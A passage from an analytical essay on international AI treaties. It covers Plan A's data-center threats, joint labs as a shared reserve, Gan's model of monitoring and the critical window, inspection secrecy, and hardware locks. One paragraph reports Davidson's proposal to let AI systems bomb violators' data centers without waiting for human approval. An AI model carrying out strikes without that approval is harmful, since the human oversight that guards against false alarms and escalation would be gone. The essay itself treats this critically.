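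The threat would also put far more than data centers at risk. A defector that kept its chip factories and robots could rebuild quickly, so Plan A confines those to zones that the rival can easily destroy. Davidson argues that by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to loosen chip export controls, where far less was at stake.

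Friedman, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks the exposed data centers could themselves start a crisis. Unlike a nuclear submarine, a data center in Mongolia can't survive an attack and be used to strike back later, so its owner can't safely wait. If the US government expected to lose the data center, it would be tempted to use it for a breakout first, and China would be tempted to seize or sabotage it before that happened. A false alarm could have the same effect. Friedman also objects that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with their own interests, not just convenient locations.

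Members also need a way to respond to suspected violations that stops short of destruction. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the AI Futures Project's plan for having no procedure to settle disputes before each side wrecks the other's most valuable investments, and asks whether the intention is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The criticism is fair, because a government that suspects a violation but cannot prove it has to choose between doing nothing and destroying an industry. Partial penalties, such as shutting down a tenth of the suspect's chips for a month, would be more credible threats.

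Davidson suggests that as the stock of chips grows, governments could let reliable AI systems bomb the data centers of any country they find violating the treaty, without waiting for human approval. This would address doubts about whether governments would act quickly enough, or be willing to act at all, but it would make false alarms much more dangerous. No government has come close to accepting the idea.

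He would rather stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. He is not sure this would be safer overall. But if it turned out badly, members could add hardware later, whereas a government that has spent years building data centers will be very reluctant to destroy them. That is a strong argument for starting with fewer chips in an agreement that has roughly even odds of surviving a decade.

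Friedman would begin even more modestly, with narrow obligations, limited inspections, reversible concessions, and withdrawal periods. A state leaving such an agreement would take little new capacity with it, but the agreement would also restrain its members less while they stayed.

### The joint lab as a collective hedge

States that closed their own programs might be able to rely on the joint lab as a shared reserve. If one member left to race, the lab could speed up its work on behalf of the others or give them models to defend themselves with. The lab would already have chips and staff, so it would need almost no time to prepare. Members would also have fewer national reserves to fear in a crisis, because most could not start a race alone.

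In the early 1960s, NATO considered a Multilateral Force of 25 ships, with crews from several countries, carrying 200 American nuclear missiles. The United States hoped that a share in this force would satisfy allies, above all West Germany, that might otherwise want their own nuclear weapons. But the United States would have kept a veto over any launch. Allies who doubted that it would risk American cities to defend them had the same reason to doubt that it would release the missiles, and the plan had failed by the mid-1960s.

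A joint lab would have the same weakness if the most likely defector could stop it from responding. Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, for example, gives the United States 52 percent of the votes. If the United States left and its votes still counted toward the total, the other founders would have 48 percent, too few even for an ordinary decision. The treaty would have to suspend a member's votes as soon as that member gave notice of withdrawal or inspectors found a serious breach.

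The encrypted weights would be less of an obstacle. If any six of the nine founders could unlock them, the eight that remained would hold two more parts of the key than they needed. But if three of the eight hesitated, perhaps under American pressure, the weights would stay locked. A lower threshold after a confirmed breakout would reduce this risk but also make it easier for a few members to misuse the models in ordinary times.

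The machines and people would be a more serious problem. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the companies doing the work would probably be American, so the US government could order them to stop serving the lab. The other members would then have half the chips, spread over eight countries, and few of the engineers who know how to use them. To count as their hedge, the lab would need a complete second team outside the United States that could train the next model alone, and enough computing power at sites the US government cannot reach.

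Sharing the lab's knowledge this widely through staff exchanges lets the lab survive one member's departure, but that member also learns how to race. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, a reader proposed posting Chinese officials and researchers in American labs, and American ones in Chinese labs, while keeping the research secret from everyone else. Another reader pointed out that if researchers then discovered a very efficient route to superintelligence, both governments would know it and could use it without telling each other. Members of a joint lab would be in the same position.

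The lab would also have to be willing to go faster. MAGIC's mandate is to stop whenever it cannot make a model safe, so a departing state that accepted more risk could overtake it. The members could keep some of the lab's chips idle and release them only after a confirmed breakout, much like Plan A's cold storage. They would have to decide in advance what evidence to require, since eight governments are unlikely to agree on it in a few weeks. The idle chips would also add to the breakout risk, because a host might be tempted to seize them.

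A small member such as New Zealand would also need assurance that the larger members would not keep the best models for themselves, which could leave it undefended even if the lab responded successfully. The treaty would have to give every remaining member a right to defensive models, preferably with working copies at a site that no single government controls. Written assurances did not protect Ukraine, so this right would be worth more if a member could use its copy without anyone's permission.

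The partnership of bridge powers would be a weaker hedge. By pooling their limited computing power, its members could make sure no foreign government could cut them off from useful models, but they could not expect to keep up if the United States raced.

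## A formal model of breakout and deterrence

Monitoring and a quick response make a secret breakout less attractive, but a government will accept only so much burden to keep an agreement going. In the preprint *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates when that burden becomes too great. The paper models two rival countries that pause frontier AI development while either could secretly resume it. The model has no joint lab, but the same test can be applied to states that belong to one.

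### Four outcomes

Gan gives each country a payoff for each way the pause could end. Survival is worth 1, and strategic control, roughly the power to shape what follows, is worth another 4. The countries share control equally if they cooperate or race openly. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

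| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and the rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Race: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it stays paused while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does, although both prefer cooperation to a race. Monitoring helps because a country that learns of a breach in time can restart its own program, which reduces the cheater's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the country that was cheated gains more from racing than from waiting.

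### Deriving the critical window

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings per month that inspectors would make while a breach continued. Findings come at random, so the chance of at least one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The response window is:

w = catch-up time − restart delay

Catch-up time is how long a secret program needs to reach the rival's frozen frontier. The restart delay is the time the rival needs to resume work after a finding.

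Monitoring deters a breach if cheating is worth no more on average than cooperating:

e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5 / 2.2, and taking logarithms gives:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring that the countries need. Each country pays 27m for monitoring and gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept at most:

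m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

That ceiling is one finding every 18 months. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring needed to deter a breach is below the ceiling, which requires a window of at least 6.89 months (0.383 / 0.0556). Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

Passing the test does not make an agreement certain. If each country expects the other to cheat, both will still race.

Deterrence also requires little detection. With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings a month are enough, although inspectors would then catch only 32 percent of breaches in time. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued control more than Gan assumes, would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

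### How the window shrinks

In the main example, one country leads by six months. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because 81 percent of its initial progress comes from what it learns from the leader. The follower has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes, and its own research is slow.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret program that starts later therefore catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

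| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter a breach would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it expects from a race, so neither would agree to pay for it.

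The last date at which an agreement is possible falls to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two. Doubling the cost of monitoring makes an agreement impossible from the beginning. Halving the cost keeps an agreement possible until month 31.8, when so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower caught up. If the countries committed to equal safety research and verified it, cooperation would be safer and the last date would extend to month 25.5.

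Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values this result depends on. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, the same formulas would give a critical window of about 8.6 months, and the agreement would fail around month 12. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust than any of the dates, since it requires only that the follower's research capacity grow while both frontiers stay frozen.

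Whether a breakout succeeds also depends on the assumed consequences of being overtaken. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI better than top human experts, at month 39.6. The breakout succeeds only if a temporary lead is decisive, for instance because the follower can use it to disable the leader's program. If only the final result matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

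### Countries with similar programs

The follower in the main example is weak on its own, with research only as fast as 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would allow. If it had the leader's computing power and were still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The United States and China probably lie between these cases. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that China had about 21 percent as much computing power as the United States in October 2025. Under Gan's square-root rule, that would let China do research at about 46 percent of American speed. In the nearest case in Gan's table, a follower at 42 percent catches up in 7.6 months, and an agreement is possible only until month 2.5. China might use its chips less efficiently or devote fewer of them to research, but month 18.9 looks optimistic for these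 two countries.

Gan takes the 12-month catch-up time from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are the group's own judgments, and the catch-up estimate depends on how much Chinese companies learn from American models.

If two countries are exactly level, a cheater moves ahead on its first day and the window as Gan defines it is zero. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a cheater would need for the breakout to be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress at the start of the pause. If a six-month lead is enough, no agreement is possible. If it takes 12 months, an agreement can last until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8. Nobody knows which figure is right, so in this model, whether equal powers can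 keep an agreement, and for how long, depends on the unsettled question of how much damage a short lead in AI can do.

The leader can also break out, and the main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as chips accumulate, the agreement's last date falls from month 18.9 to month 12.4. Unequal prospects in a race can also shorten an agreement. If the leader would gain 55 percent of control in a race, the follower gains less by cooperating, and the agreement fails at month 10.8.

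### Plan A's five-year pause

Gan offers the model as a test for Plan A, which would pause development from 2035 to 2040. With the main example's figures, deterrence would end more than three years before the pause did.

However, Plan A adds chips more slowly than Gan assumes. Davidson takes from the plan a hundredfold growth in computing power between 2033 and 2040, which means a doubling about every 12 or 13 months. Solving Gan's equations again at this rate, with the follower refitted to the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time, moves the last date to roughly month 36. Halving the cost of monitoring as well would move it to about month 70, after the pause ends. These rough calculations are not Gan's, but they suggest that Plan A could pass the test if monitoring were cheap and both countries limited the growth of their chip stocks.

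Plan A's members publish their research, which would bring the countries closer together and shorten the window. But each could also destroy the other's new data centers, a threat that Gan's model does not include. If the threat worked, a cheater would lose the extra chips that shorten the window.

### Applying the test to the two lab designs

Gan does not compare joint labs, but the formula can be used with windows that represent them. The first two rows below use Gan's catch-up times. The other rows use assumed times, chosen to show what determines the result.

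| Arrangement | Catch-up time | Delay before others respond | Window | Findings needed per month | Below the 0.056 ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence with limits: weak follower | 12 months | None | 12 months | 0.032 | Yes |
| Coexistence with limits: equal computing power, six months apart | 4.4 months | None | 4.4 months | 0.087 | No |
| Monopoly: national programs dismantled, lab cannot respond | 24 months | 18 months | 6 months | 0.064 | No |
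| Monopoly: lab can respond at once | 24 months | None | 24 months | 0.016 | Yes |
| Monopoly: the host takes over the lab's site | 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 0.128 | No |

Coexistence with limits fails between strong, similar powers because a cheater needs so little time to break out. Cheaper inspections would help only briefly. At half of Gan's monitoring cost, the 4.4-month window would be long enough at first but too short after about five months of chip growth.

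Dismantling national programs slows the cheater, but it also slows everyone who would have to respond. If the cheater needs 24 months to catch up and the others need 18 months to rebuild, the window is only six months. A monopoly could therefore fail the same test as coexistence. It passes if the joint lab can act as the members' shared reserve. With a 24-month catch-up time, the lab could take up to 17 months to respond.

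A monopoly deters breakout only if every member that might break out faces a long enough window, so it could deter New Zealand and still fail to deter the United States. In the last row, the host starts with the lab's machines and the other members need three months to get a second site working. Monitoring strong enough to deter the host would cost each country about 3.4, more than twice what it gains by cooperating. The members would do better to lengthen the window by spreading the lab's machines and staff among several countries.

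The window would still shrink under a monopoly that, like MAGIC, leaves ordinary data centers in national hands. If the 24 months consisted entirely of research on existing chips, and computing power kept doubling every six months, the window would fall below 6.89 months after about 31 months. Construction and hiring would not speed up as computing power grew, so a treaty that removed the chips would protect its members for longer. Advancing the frontier at the lab could also help, but only if members could not easily take its methods home. In Gan's main example, halving what the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months.

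The earlier estimates of breakout time give similar results. A state with its chips, staff and weights intact might need 4 to 10 months to break out, so it would pass Gan's test only if it took close to 10 months and the others responded within about three. A disarmed state might need 11 to 38 months. Even 11 months would leave a long enough window if the lab could respond within about four.

### Announced departures

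Gan's game covers secret breaches, not lawful withdrawal. If a state announced its departure, the others could restart at once without having to detect a breach. The departing state would then expect the race payoff of 1.0 instead of 2.5, so no government with Gan's payoffs would leave openly while the others still had time to respond.

Real governments might leave because their payoffs have changed. A state that expected little benefit from the joint lab, or saw an outsider overtaking it, could come to value membership at less than 1.0. A larger share of the lab's benefits might keep that state in, but better inspections would not. Gan's model has only two countries, with fixed payoffs, so it cannot represent an outsider's progress or one departure leading to others.

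In the game, a cheater also cannot stop once it has started, and every finding is true and public. In reality, a government might doubt an inspector's report or restart its program because of a mistaken one. Repeated dealings could also make cooperation easier than in the model, because a state that cheated would put future agreements at risk.

### What inspectors learn

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but inspections also reveal secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

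Their assumptions about cost are the reverse of Gan's. They assume that inspectors' budgets are negligible compared with the cost of an arms race, and find that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating. This holds even when one state can arm quickly and the other responds slowly, because with perfect monitoring the slow state would learn of the cheating at once and be no worse off than without a deal.

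Secrecy would make Gan's test harder to pass. Suppose the loss of secrets grew with the amount of monitoring and so acted as an additional cost. In the main example, each unit of monitoring costs 27, and Gan's agreement becomes impossible from the start once that cost exceeds 47. A loss of secrets about three-quarters as large as the resource cost would therefore be enough to prevent the agreement. The problem would also grow over time, because the countries need twice as much monitoring after two years as on the first day.

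Coe and Vaynman support their argument with three historical rivalries. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. These cases show that governments refuse inspections for reasons other than hiding a violation, but they don't show how often the same fear would block an AI treaty.

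AI looks like a difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. Data centers have both lawful and forbidden uses, and some may hold military or intelligence work. Inspectors could ask for less detail under a monopoly than under coexistence with limits, because any large national training run would violate the monopoly. But a complete ban needs more reliable detection, because one violation changes the balance of power more. Coe and Vaynman make this point about nuclear weapons, where a limit of one hundred needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

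The model also includes a move close to an announced withdrawal, in which a state shuts out the inspectors and then starts to arm. The other side can respond immediately, but it loses the access that might have helped it attack. A state that thinks inspections have made it vulnerable may therefore leave openly even when it could cheat in secret. Iran, whose inspected nuclear sites have been bombed, has an obvious reason to think this way.

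### Hardware locks and the first defector

Chips that report only agreed facts could reduce the exposure. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a secure processor to AI chips. The processor could confirm what the chips had been used for or block forbidden work. They also ask which kind of agreement would give the first defector the smallest advantage.

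In their model, cooperation is worth 1 to each of two blocs, and losing a race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Let U be the value of winning, D the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if:

U × (1 − D) × q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 (U) and the risk of catastrophe (D) is 10 percent, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 0.74. If U rises to 2, the limit falls to 0.56, so even a small head start would make defection worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie's inequality implies that no head start could make defection worthwhile once D exceeds 1 − 1/U, but they mistakenly give the threshold as 1/U. If U is 3, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 67 percent, rather than the 33 percent that their stated threshold gives.

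They think an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by chips. Under verification, a state that discovers a breach can abandon the limits immediately, which keeps q close to one half. Under chip enforcement, a state that finds a way around the rules can race ahead while its rivals' chips remain locked. But verification also leaves every member with the unrestricted computing power that Davidson calls dry tinder. It would also be too slow if breaking the rules for a few hours could give a state a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie considered implausible in 2025.

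In their model, a higher risk of catastrophe always makes defection less attractive, because they assume that the other side will respond by racing. Gan treats the response as a choice. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those simulated for the main example, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather wait than restart, so the threat to restart would not deter a cheater that knew this. Safety research during the pause eventually makes racing less dangerous and the threat believable, so an agreement becomes possible at month 6.1, but it fails again after month 10.4.

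Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal for hardware locks, a departing state could not by itself rewrite the rules on its existing chips. It would have to make new chips without the locks, which would take time and give the other members warning. The members could also set the chips' software to expire unless enough of them approved an extension, so a departing state's chips might stop working or accept only small jobs. As with a kill switch, a member could use this power to extract concessions.

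A joint lab could avoid the main weakness of enforced rules if its own chips were exempt. National chips would stay locked, and the lab could still respond as soon as one member escaped the restrictions. But the country hosting the exempt chips would then have even more reason to seize them.
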